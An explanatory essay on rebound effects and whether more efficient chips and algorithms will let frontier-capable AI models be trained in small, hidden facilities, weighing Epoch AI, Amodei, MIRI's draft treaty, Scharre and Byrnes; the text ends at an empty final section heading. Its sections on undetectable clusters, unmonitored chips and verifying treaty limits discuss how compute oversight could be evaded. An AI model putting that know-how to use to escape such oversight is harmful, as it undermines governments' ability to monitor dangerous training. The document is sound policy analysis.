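# Rebound effects and whether more efficient hardware shrinks the physical footprint of frontier AI

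## What efficiency, rebound and physical footprint mean

The physical footprint of an AI model is the electricity, chips, floor space and number of sites its developer needs to train it. The most capable models now have very large footprints, and many proposed rules for AI depend on that. Governments that want to license the biggest training runs, or cap them by treaty, have to know where they happen. The usual assumption is that nobody can miss a facility that draws as much power as a town. Each generation of AI hardware does more computation per watt and per dollar. Whether this shrinks the facilities, and so undermines the assumption, depends on what developers do with the savings. Economists have argued over the same kind of question since an 1865 debate about coal.

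### Training runs and the frontier

A training run is a long calculation that adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model does well on a large body of data. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts recent frontier runs at around 10^26 FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one operation each per second, they would need about 400 million years to finish one such run.

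A frontier training run uses about as much computation, or compute, as the largest runs of its time. The term is relative, so a run of 10^26 FLOP that is at the frontier today will no longer be there once developers move on to larger runs. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies use many times as much compute on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on the final run.

Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts often count computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of a single H100, a data-center chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and a newer chip three times as fast counts as three. A site can therefore gain H100-equivalents while its number of chips falls, so the figure is not a reliable measure of physical size.

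### Three kinds of efficiency, four measures of size

"Efficiency" has three meanings here. Energy efficiency is computation per joule, or equivalently FLOP per second per watt. Cost efficiency is computation per dollar, counting chips, buildings and electricity. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, and it can improve without new chips. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, and V3 still matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B. Epoch AI treats this as part of a long trend. Its best estimate, which it calls very uncertain, is that the compute needed for a given level of performance in pre-training (the stage in which a language model learns from bulk text) falls by a factor of about three each year.

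Footprint has four measures: megawatts of power, number of chips, floor area and number of sites. They often change together, but not always. Operators who pack chips more densely and cool them with liquid save floor area but not power. Operators who link several data centers by fiber-optic cable make each site smaller without changing the total. Different measures also matter to different inspectors. A utility knows about megawatts, a chip seller knows about chips, and an analyst with satellite pictures sees roofs and cooling equipment. Ostrovsky's guide outlines these features on an image of one of Meta's data centers.

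### How power, compute and time fit together

One identity ties most of this together:

average power = total training FLOP / (delivered FLOP per joule × run duration)

The word "delivered" matters because no run keeps its chips busy all the time, and other equipment in the building also uses electricity. Ostrovsky puts the chips' share at less than half of an AI data center's power, with much of the rest going to cooling.

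An example with round numbers shows how this works. Suppose a chip can do 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak, roughly an H100, and the run gets 40 percent of that. Suppose too that the whole site draws 1,600 watts per chip. Each chip then delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 2.5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule of site electricity. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs 4 × 10^14 joules. Spread over 10^7 seconds, a little under four months, that comes to 40 megawatts and 25,000 chips. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) cites a figure of 100 megawatts for one large data center, about as much as 100,000 households use. At that rate, the run would draw as much power as about 40,000 households.

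People tend to forget that the power and chips a developer needs depend on duration. A developer who can wait eight months instead of four for the same computation needs half as much of both.

The three efficiencies relate to the identity differently. Energy efficiency is in the denominator, so doubling it halves the power for a run of fixed size. Algorithmic efficiency lowers the numerator, as long as the developer is content with the same capability. Cost efficiency does not appear in the identity. Cheaper chips that use just as many joules per FLOP do not reduce the power a given run needs, but they let a developer afford a larger run. The identity always holds, but using it to predict the footprint requires knowing how the numerator responds when computing gets better and cheaper, which is the subject of the literature on rebound.

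### Jevons and the coal question

In *The Coal Question*, William Stanley Jevons (1865) argued that burning coal more efficiently would eventually increase Britain's consumption of it. He called the opposite view, common in the 1860s, that efficiency could make up for a failing coal supply, "wholly a confusion of ideas". The coal an industry burns equals the number of works times the average amount burned in each. If ironmasters learn to make iron with less coal, their profits rise and attract new capital, the price of pig iron falls, and buyers want more of it. Eventually, Jevons argued, the additional furnaces more than make up for the lower consumption of each one. Even if this doesn't happen within a single trade, he thought, that trade's growth increases activity in others that also burn coal.

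Jevons illustrates this with the steam engine. Thomas Savery's early version wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it. In Jevons's words, "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Later engineers raised the work done per bushel of coal ten- or fifteen-fold in less than a century, and engines spread to mines, waterworks and factories. Jevons expected further gains to bring in uses that were then nearly profitable, such as steam ploughing. He also reports that Scottish ironmakers cut the coal needed per ton of iron to less than a third, while total coal use in the trade rose tenfold.

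He also excluded household coal, about a third of the total, from his argument, though later retellings tend to omit this exception. He thought that if families burned less coal, most of what they saved would stay in the ground for later generations.

The rebound effect is the part of an expected saving that is lost because greater efficiency raises use. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) gives the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model should save 10 kilowatt-hours, but if the owner runs it more and uses 1 of those 10, the rebound is 10 percent. Jevons claimed a rebound above 100 percent, which means that total use rises. Economists call this backfire, or the Jevons paradox.

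The strong claim returned in the 1980s, when Daniel Khazzoom and Leonard Brookes independently argued that energy efficiency tends to raise energy use across a whole economy. In 1992 Harry Saunders named this the Khazzoom–Brookes postulate and showed that it follows from standard growth theory under a wide range of assumptions. Gillingham and colleagues object that Saunders's simple model has consumers treat energy-intensive goods as perfect substitutes for other goods, and that this assumption alone can produce backfire. If producers must instead combine energy, labor and capital in fixed proportions, the rebound is zero. Models of this kind can give nearly any answer depending on the assumptions chosen, so the question has to be settled by measurement.

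### When does energy use actually rise?

In the simplest case, energy is the only cost. The size of the rebound then depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent.

Let efficiency improve by a factor g, while the price of a joule stays the same. Each FLOP now takes 1/g as much energy, so its price falls to 1/g of what it was. If demand has a constant elasticity e, buyers respond by using g^e times as many FLOP. Each of those takes 1/g of the old energy, so total energy use changes by

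g^e × 1/g = g^(e−1)

When efficiency improves, energy use rises if the elasticity e exceeds 1, falls if e is below 1, and stays the same if e equals 1. With a tenfold gain in efficiency and an e of 0.5, energy use drops to about a third of its old level. It would have dropped to a tenth if buyers had not responded. With an e of 1.5, energy use roughly triples.

For small gains, the rebound percentage equals the elasticity, so an elasticity of 0.5 means a 50 percent rebound. Real computing also has costs other than energy, so a gain in energy efficiency lowers the price by less and demand responds less.

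The formula can also be used to check Jevons's claim. If a threefold saving of coal per ton caused a tenfold rise in coal use, the elasticity of demand would have been about 3, and higher still because coal was only part of the cost of iron. Cheaper iron alone is unlikely to have raised demand that much. Victorian Britain was industrializing quickly, and some of the new demand would surely have come anyway. The Scottish figures show that efficiency and coal consumption rose together, but not how much of the rise in consumption was due to efficiency.

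### What energy economists have measured

Most measured elasticities are well below 1. Gillingham and colleagues selected the studies they trusted most on driving, gasoline and household electricity in rich countries. Those studies imply a direct rebound of 5 to 40 percent, mostly 5 to 25. Direct rebound is extra use of the same service, as when the owner of an efficient car drives more. The owner may also spend the saved money on a flight, which is indirect rebound. If enough drivers switch to efficient cars, gasoline gets cheaper and other people burn more of it. Gillingham and colleagues do not expect total rebound to exceed 60 percent in most cases, though they offer this only as a subjective judgment. They find little support for backfire.

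Reviews of economy-wide rebound report higher numbers. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) covers 21 studies that simulate an economy sector by sector, with an average rebound of 58 percent, and 12 studies that use other methods, with an average of 71 percent. Three of those 12 put rebound above 100 percent. Brockway and colleagues conclude that rebound may erode more than half of the expected savings. Berner, Bruns and colleagues (2021) use statistical analysis of past data to estimate a rebound of 78 to 101 percent within two years in France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. Stern (2020), in *How large is the economy-wide rebound effect?*, calls the evidence mixed. He finds that some recent models give about 100 percent, but that more research is needed to confirm or refute them.

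The high estimates come from simulations and statistical studies, and both have weaknesses. When researchers varied the assumptions in the simulations, the estimated rebound ranged from about 12 percent to more than 200 percent. One study of Scotland found backfire from a 5 percent efficiency improvement across its industries, while a study of the same improvement in the whole United Kingdom found a rebound of around 30 percent. Brockway and colleagues attribute most of the difference to Scotland's large exports of electricity. Gillingham and colleagues stress a different problem with the statistical studies. A clean test would compare the same world with and without the improvement, but economists can observe only one history, in which efficiency, incomes and energy use have all grown together for a century. Still, quite different methods repeatedly produce estimates above 50 percent, and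 it seems fair to treat a large economy-wide rebound as likely and general backfire as unproven.

Epoch AI warns against using evidence from energy to predict rebound in AI, because rebound varies so much between markets. More efficient use of water has often raised total consumption, while better fuel economy in cars mostly reduces fuel use.

Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) recount in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* that between 2010 and 2018, before the AI boom, computation in the world's data centers grew by 550 percent while their electricity use grew by only about 6 percent. Efficiency must therefore have improved roughly sixfold. In the one-cost formula, those numbers give an elasticity almost exactly at the threshold of 1. The true value was probably lower, because people would have wanted more video and cloud storage even at constant prices. Wiesner and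 colleagues add that each of those earlier waves of demand slowed as its market matured. They doubt that this will happen with AI models that improve with every additional unit of computation, and much of the disagreement about the future footprint is over whether they are right.

One view is that developers will keep spending the savings from more efficient hardware on larger training runs, so frontier AI will stay in very large data centers whatever the chips are made of. Another is that the savings will let developers train capable models in facilities small enough to hide, so rules that depend on finding large sites will stop working. A third view combines the two: the frontier stays large because the biggest developers use the efficiency gains to train more capable models, while the facility needed for any fixed capability keeps shrinking, so more actors can reach what was once the frontier.

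## The view that savings go into larger training runs

In January 2025 investors briefly bet that AI developers would respond to efficiency gains by buying fewer chips. DeepSeek had just released R1, a reasoning model based on V3, which had taken about a tenth of the compute of comparable models to train. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent. On January 27 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, answered with a post that began "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that the use of AI would skyrocket as it became more efficient and accessible (Fortune, 2025).

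Microsoft sells computing capacity, so Nadella had a financial reason to hope this was true. Within weeks, Epoch AI published a more careful argument for the same conclusion. It called the analogy misleading, since most studies of modern energy markets find no backfire, and based its argument on how AI models improve and what they might replace.

### Why a better method can justify a larger run

The argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that a model's performance improves smoothly with more training compute. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic and was among the first to document scaling laws, gives an invented example in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. A $1 million model might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent, and a $100 million model 60 percent.

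Suppose a new algorithm or chip doubles what each dollar buys. Solving 60 percent of the tasks then costs $50 million. A developer that had budgeted $100 million can keep the other half, or it can spend the full amount and get what $200 million used to buy, which on this curve is about 66 percent. Amodei claims that companies spend the full amount, so the savings end up "entirely devoted to training smarter models", limited only by a company's finances. He thinks people who expect cheaper AI to need fewer chips are assuming that its quality will stay the same.

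He also saw nothing unusual in DeepSeek's costs. He guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year, and he judged V3 to be close to US models seven to ten months older. A much cheaper model was due around then, and companies had already assumed it in their spending plans.

Epoch AI calls this mechanism the performance effect. Efficiency gains let every developer reach a higher capability with the same investment, which makes large runs more lucrative. The same gains also let more developers reach a given capability, which Epoch AI calls the access effect. The balance between the two effects varies by technique. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger model's outputs, mostly widens access. DeepSeek's main innovations in V3 were architectural changes that should also help at unprecedented scale, so Epoch AI expected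 them to encourage the biggest developers to train even larger models.

Scaling laws alone do not show that spending will rise, though. On Amodei's curve, going from $100 million to $200 million adds six points both before and after the improvement. If each point is worth the same amount of money, the most profitable budget does not change, and the developer reinvests exactly what it saved. Budgets rise only if later points are worth more than earlier ones. Amodei believes they are, and suggests that another tenfold increase in spending might take a model from an undergraduate's skill to a PhD's. This is a judgment about what customers will pay for, which scaling laws do not measure.

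Facilities would stay large even on a constant budget. If the improvement is algorithmic, the developer runs the same chips for the same time, and the power draw stays the same. If the improvement comes from new chips, the result depends on whether the price of a FLOP falls faster than the energy it takes. If the price falls faster, the same budget buys a facility that draws more power than the old one.

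### What happens to a developer that saves

Competition makes it harder for developers to keep the savings. Efficient methods spread, and Amodei expected both US and Chinese developers to adopt whatever was new in DeepSeek's methods. If two rivals both get the doubling in the example and only one spends the $50 million it saves on more training, the other has to sell a 60 percent model against a 66 percent one.

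A company that stopped improving its model would also soon be competing with free ones. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months since January 2026. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei predicted that models of DeepSeek's quality would become very cheap to produce, while several companies, probably including DeepSeek, would spend much more on stronger ones.

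Epoch AI sees some merit in the idea that a developer with less money could win through efficiency, because a shortage of compute pushes researchers toward risky methods that might save a lot of it. But testing whether a method still works at scale takes large experiments, and the richest developers can run more of them.

The recent growth in AI companies' compute budgets looks like a race. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending grew about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's grew threefold. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Demand for Anthropic's models was growing rapidly too, so some of the increase went to serving customers, and the totals do not show how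 much was motivated by fear of a rival.

### A market as large as wages

Someone eventually has to pay for larger training runs. Epoch AI argues that the money can come from replacing human labor with AI, because the market for labor is far larger than any that computing has served so far.

How cheaper AI affects spending depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers switch between two things when their relative price changes. If AI becomes one percent cheaper relative to everything else, buyers use σ percent more of it relative to everything else. If the relative price of AI falls by a factor g, the ratio of spending on AI to spending on other things is multiplied by g^(σ−1). The algebra is the same as for energy use in the previous section, so the ratio rises only if σ is greater than 1.

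A lower price raises AI's share of total spending when σ is above 1 (the two goods are gross substitutes) and reduces it when σ is below 1 (they are gross complements). With a σ of 2, for example, a tenfold fall in price raises the spending ratio tenfold. A better algorithm works like a price cut because it lowers the cost of getting a given result from AI.

In early 2025, Epoch AI put spending on computing hardware at about 0.6 percent of US GDP and the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, at about 60 percent. It argued that if AI could do everything workers do, businesses would have reason to move their wage spending to compute until compute's share roughly matched labor's current share, a 100-fold rise. The dollar increase would be larger still if automation also made the economy grow faster.

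How quickly this could happen depends on how far σ is above 1. For compute to rise from 0.6 percent to 60 percent of all spending, its price would have to fall 250-fold if σ is 2, or 60,000-fold if σ is 1.5. If the price fell threefold each year, that would take about five and ten years, respectively. σ is unlikely to stay constant over such a large price range, so these figures only show how sensitive the forecast is to σ.

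The 100-fold figure is also closer to a ceiling than a forecast. Employers spend 60 percent of GDP on labor at human wages. If machines did the same work at a hundredth of the cost, spending on them would be 0.6 percent of GDP, about what was already spent on hardware. Spending would approach the wage bill only if businesses wanted far more work done once it became cheap. A σ above 1 means that they would, so the argument is consistent, but it rests on an assumed elasticity rather than a measured one.

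Few measurements of σ, the elasticity of substitution, exist, and they disagree. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 for capital and labor in the United States, which would make them complements, but these estimates concern traditional capital, not AI. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily compute replaces researchers at AI companies, and the result depends on how compute is measured. σ is 2.58 for raw compute but about zero for experiments at the scale of a frontier model. The results differ because frontier models have grown so fast that the price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages, even as raw compute got much cheaper.

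### Computing has stalled before

The most serious objection to Epoch AI's argument appears in its own essay. The economist William Nordhaus found that the inflation-adjusted cost of computing fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computing rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 percent of US GDP in 2000, which fits the argument. But after the dot-com crash that share declined, even though computing kept getting cheaper. In the terms above, computing went from a gross substitute to a gross complement.

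Epoch AI suspects that demand for AI could level off once nearly everyone has a good model for routine tasks, just as someone who has a phone gets little use from a second one. A method that halves the computing needed would then mostly reduce the amount of computing done.

Epoch AI replies that demand for a technology able to do people's jobs would not saturate like demand for phones. It acknowledges that if deep learning is about to stall near the level of chatbots, efficiency should lower spending. Epoch AI did not expect a stall, because a decade of larger training runs had kept producing new abilities, and developers were already working on agents that could carry out long tasks by themselves.

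The evidence since then favors Epoch AI on capability but is thinner on labor. In July, *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) found that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every several months. Its job-market indicators still showed only concentrated effects, with no broad displacement of workers.

Computing's share of GDP has started to rise again. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates it at about 1.5 percent in the first quarter of 2026, up from an average of 0.7 percent from 2015 to 2022. AI accounts for about 0.8 points of this. Her measure is broader than the one behind the essay's 0.6 percent figure because it includes data center buildings and networking equipment. Even so, the share is probably now above its 2000 peak.

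The labor share, by contrast, has fallen to 52.8 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. With computing at 1.5 percent, the 100-fold gap between the two shares shrinks to about 35-fold, though part of the change comes from the wider definition of computing. The lower labor share does not prove that AI is replacing workers. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve's Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, long before language models.

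### Spending since DeepSeek

The investors who sold in January 2025 were wrong, because big technology companies went on to spend more. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up capital spending at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total was about $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023, rose to $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026. The forecast equals 2.4 percent of US GDP, although the spending is worldwide and includes items such as Amazon's warehouses.

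Later results are in line with that. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts capital spending by the four largest spenders at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent in a year. Meta told investors that it expected to make its Muse AI more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and in the same quarter it raised the low end of its spending forecast. Microsoft expects to spend about $170 billion in 2026. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Amodei's remark about financial limits may become relevant, since Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the past year.

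Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes falling compute costs and rising total spending as a classic Jevons paradox. The figures refute the idea that efficiency must reduce spending, but they don't show that efficiency caused the rise, because companies might have built just as eagerly with less efficient chips. The Scottish iron figures had the same limitation.

Most of this money is not for frontier training either. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI at all. This matters because the two halves of the argument concern different kinds of computing. Replacing labor means running finished models for many customers, which operators can do from separate sites. Only the performance effect gives a developer a reason to make a single training run larger.

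Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, come closer to testing that effect. They estimated the energy used to train 234 notable models, most of them language models, released over about a decade. Chips' computation per watt grew exponentially over that time, yet training runs on more efficient chips tended to use more energy. Morand and colleagues conclude that developers mostly used the gains for larger training runs. More efficient chips are also newer, and developers have had more money in recent years for many reasons, so the correlation probably overstates the effect of efficiency. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with developers using the gains to cut their energy use. The largest data centers have also kept growing, with the record power capacity at a single site doubling every ten months since mid-2024, according to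 Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Morand and colleagues also found that developers still train models with very little energy, and Amodei's own figures allow for small projects. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Writing about smuggled chips, he argued that $10 billion of economic activity is hard to hide but $1 billion can be hidden. If training costs do fall fourfold a year, a developer who can hide $1 billion of spending can train a much better model with it each year.

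## The view that capable models will be trained in small, hidden facilities

People who worry about hidden facilities can accept that the biggest data centers will keep growing, because the existence of larger models does not make a smaller dangerous model any safer. If a model can help someone create and release a pandemic virus, it can do so whether or not another company owns a model a hundred times larger.

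### Danger as a fixed level

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) presents the most recent version of the argument. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. He calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. The definition does not depend on how the model ranks against others.

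Barnett thinks governments have to stop developers before they train such a model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. For the best open models, the weights (the numbers that training produces) take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. A limit on training compute therefore works only if dangerous models need clusters too large to hide and models trained below the limit are harmless.

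The same reasoning applies to counting chips. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), argues that risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If governments monitored 99 percent of them, about 200,000 would remain unmonitored. That is eight times the number needed for the 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example, although chips scattered among many owners would be much harder to use.

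### The falling cost of a given capability

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made an early projection in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024). Extending the trends of the time, he estimated that the cost of training a model to any given capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year, the same as Amodei's guess. He put the full cost of a leading model in early 2024, including experiments, at around $100 million. At that rate of decline, an equally capable model would cost about $100,000 in 2029.

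Better algorithms account for most of this. Scharre put the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency at eight to nine months, or about 2.7-fold growth a year, which leaves about 1.5-fold a year for cheaper hardware. He therefore expected US limits on chip exports to China to cause only a short delay. A developer stuck with older chips might pay ten times as much for training by 2027 and stop competing at the frontier. As long as new algorithms stayed public, it could still match each frontier model two to three years later.

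Scharre projected that frontier training runs would grow to about 1,000 times GPT-4's compute by the late 2020s or early 2030s, and that only a handful of companies could afford them. He still favored regulating compute, but expected regulation only to slow the spread of capabilities.

Some newer estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 16- to 60-fold each year for developers catching up with the frontier, compared with the usual estimate of about threefold.

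It is less clear how much of this efficiency gain a small facility gets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an estimate that algorithms had made pre-training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested the key innovations in small experiments and could account for less than a tenfold gain. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, many past improvements help larger training runs more. If so, some of the measured gain is available only to developers with large clusters, and a group with a few dozen chips will fall further behind the trend than Scharre's figures suggest.

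### Why MIRI would restrict research

The draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, they would draw about 26 kilowatts and need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. That safety margin disappears quickly if algorithms keep improving.

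Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their first reason for doing it anyway is the steady threefold gain each year. To keep the same assurance, governments would have to cut the size of the largest cluster they leave unmonitored to a third each year. The limit would fall from 16 chips to five after one year and to less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is feasible and consider wrong in any case.

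They also worry that a sudden jump in efficiency could give inspectors little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A method outside deep learning could be a bigger problem, because it might need so few chips from the start that a treaty based on counting them would fail.

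Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives an informal guess that a ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, the 16-chip limit would take at least 25 years to shrink to a single chip, instead of two and a half years. That estimate is probably too hopeful, because the same paper predicts that AI systems will do a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect, and interviews with scientists would reveal little about that work.

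Hardware would keep improving even under a perfect research ban. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two rival countries that pause frontier development while the world's compute keeps growing. A secret project then needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, which leaves the other country less time to respond. In Gan's worked example, the pause is sustainable for about 19 months, and cheaper monitoring can extend that to about 32 months.

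The treaty's supporters would track chips rather than rely on spotting buildings. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) preferred to track chips from the factory, partly because secret data centers may be hard to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could keep tracking new chips even if a violation came to need very few of them. In their analysis, finding chips hidden before the agreement began is the first task to become infeasible as the compute needed for a violation falls.

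### Byrnes and the brain-like algorithm

All of this extrapolates from language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues to AI safety, expects a break with those trends. He believes language models will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at essentially everything. He thinks they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that developers compensate with huge amounts of compute and engineering. He guesses that someone will find the missing algorithm in 5 to 25 years.

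Byrnes cites the human cortex as evidence that such an algorithm exists. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, and he regards it as one fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. Its design has to fit in the genome, which is small. Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet humans invented farming, science and rockets without further changes to that design.

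An earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023), estimates the computing this takes. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal every one to ten seconds. Byrnes counts one FLOP per signal, which gives at most 10^14 FLOP per second. An Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, can do 8.3 × 10^13. He gives 75 percent odds that one PC with such a card could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, once researchers had spent a few years refining the software.

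Running a model usually takes far less compute than training it. Byrnes cites an estimate that training a future AI would take several hundred million times as much compute as a year of its work. For a person the ratio is about 20, because an engineer takes about 20 years to grow up and learn the job. If a brain-like AI had a similar ratio, the hardware that runs it could also train it. In the 2025 essay he expects developers to train one on something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks. He thinks tens of thousands of actors worldwide could do this, and that knowing the location of every giant data center would be "only marginally helpful".

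### What a 20-watt brain proves

People often state the existence proof in terms of power, noting that a human brain runs on about 20 watts. Byrnes doesn't use that figure, but it makes his argument easier to test. At that rate, a brain uses about 1.3 × 10^10 joules in 20 years. The example run of 10^26 FLOP used 4 × 10^14 joules, about 30,000 times as much.

Someone with ordinary chips could exploit only part of that gap. The brain might learn with less computation, which a better algorithm could imitate, or use less energy per operation, which would take different hardware to match. On Byrnes's estimate, 20 years of brain activity takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, 1,600 times less computation than the training run, which leaves hardware to explain only the remaining factor of 20.

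Other estimates attribute different shares of the gap to the algorithm and the hardware. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, an essay that disputes how much room for improvement biology has left, puts 30 years of human learning at 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. The bottom of that range matches Byrnes's estimate. At the top of the range, the algorithm accounts for a factor of only about 15 and the hardware for about 2,000.

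This uncertainty makes a large difference to the size of the building. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, a four-month run of 10^23 FLOP would take 25 chips and 40 kilowatts, while 10^25 FLOP would take 2,500 chips and 4 megawatts. The brain's 20-watt power use is compatible with either amount of training compute. The critical essay predicts that human-level AI will need about as much training compute as GPT-4. Byrnes cites 2 × 10^25 FLOP for that model, which would take about 8 megawatts, well below the 40 megawatts of the example run.

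Byrnes's expectation is at the optimistic end of his own numbers. Ten H100s running for two weeks would perform about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a tenth of what he thinks a brain does in 20 years. His expectation depends on software that wastes less computation than the brain does, and the brain is not evidence that such software exists.

Memory could also be a bottleneck. A synapse both stores information and computes with it, while a graphics chip has to fetch data from separate memory. For this reason, Jacob Cannell, a critic whom Byrnes consulted, expects training to need about 1,000 graphics chips. Byrnes replied that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of incompressible information. He later raised his estimate to 100 gigabytes after a reader brought up Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized thousands of books. The higher estimate reduces the number of times an RTX 4090 could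 read through all of that information from a hundred per second to ten, but Byrnes did not change his odds.

Evolution is harder to account for. Natural selection tuned the design of a newborn's brain over an enormous number of lifetimes, and the energy a person uses in 20 years of growing up doesn't include any of that. Byrnes thinks a small team could find the important settings by trial and error because the genome has so little room for them. But even a short specification can take a very long search to find. The size of the search affects when the algorithm is found and who gets it first, though it wouldn't make later training runs any larger once someone had published the result.

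Byrnes concedes that finding the brain's algorithm may be hard, and in 2025 he compared it to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still unsolved despite a $1 million prize. He expects language models to be no more than useful tools in the search. If they lead it instead, the companies with the largest data centers have a head start.

The brain also doesn't show that anyone can manufacture something like it, because it grows its own hardware and nobody knows how to build chips that way. But a hidden facility wouldn't have to match the brain's efficiency. A machine that drew a thousand times as much power as a brain would need only 20 kilowatts.

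### The same algorithm on a bigger computer

The main reply is that large developers could use the compact algorithm too. If ten chips are enough for a human-level AI, a company with 100,000 chips can train something far more capable. The balance of power between careless small groups and large, hopefully more responsible ones then matters most.

Large developers might also reach these capabilities first. A commenter on the 2025 essay argues that early versions of any new method will be inefficient and will work only at massive scale. The commenter therefore expects someone to automate big parts of AI research on a much larger cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter estimates from the record of Go programs that going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much compute.

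Byrnes disputes the order of events. Researchers run many more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones, so a startup or a university group could find the algorithm and get it working on machines it already had.

He mainly replies that manufacturing a pandemic takes a fixed level of ability, regardless of how strong other AIs are. A stronger AI elsewhere helps only if its owners use it to protect everyone else, and he doubts that they will. He points to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Many clever people and powerful institutions could work on banning it, but most don't. Scher and colleagues add that defenders may be too slow even when they try. AI might eventually secure all critical computer systems, but attackers could get capable AI before then.

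The reply about scale matters to governments, even though Byrnes is right that a large computer does not make a small one less capable. A large developer's lead could give governments time to prepare defenses and look for hidden projects. Byrnes expects at most two years, and possibly no time at all, between the point when the new method still seems irrelevant and superintelligence. If the commenter is right, the first dangerous version will need a very large cluster, and governments that watch the large sites will have more than a year's notice before a small site can match it.

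## The view that the frontier stays large while older capabilities get small

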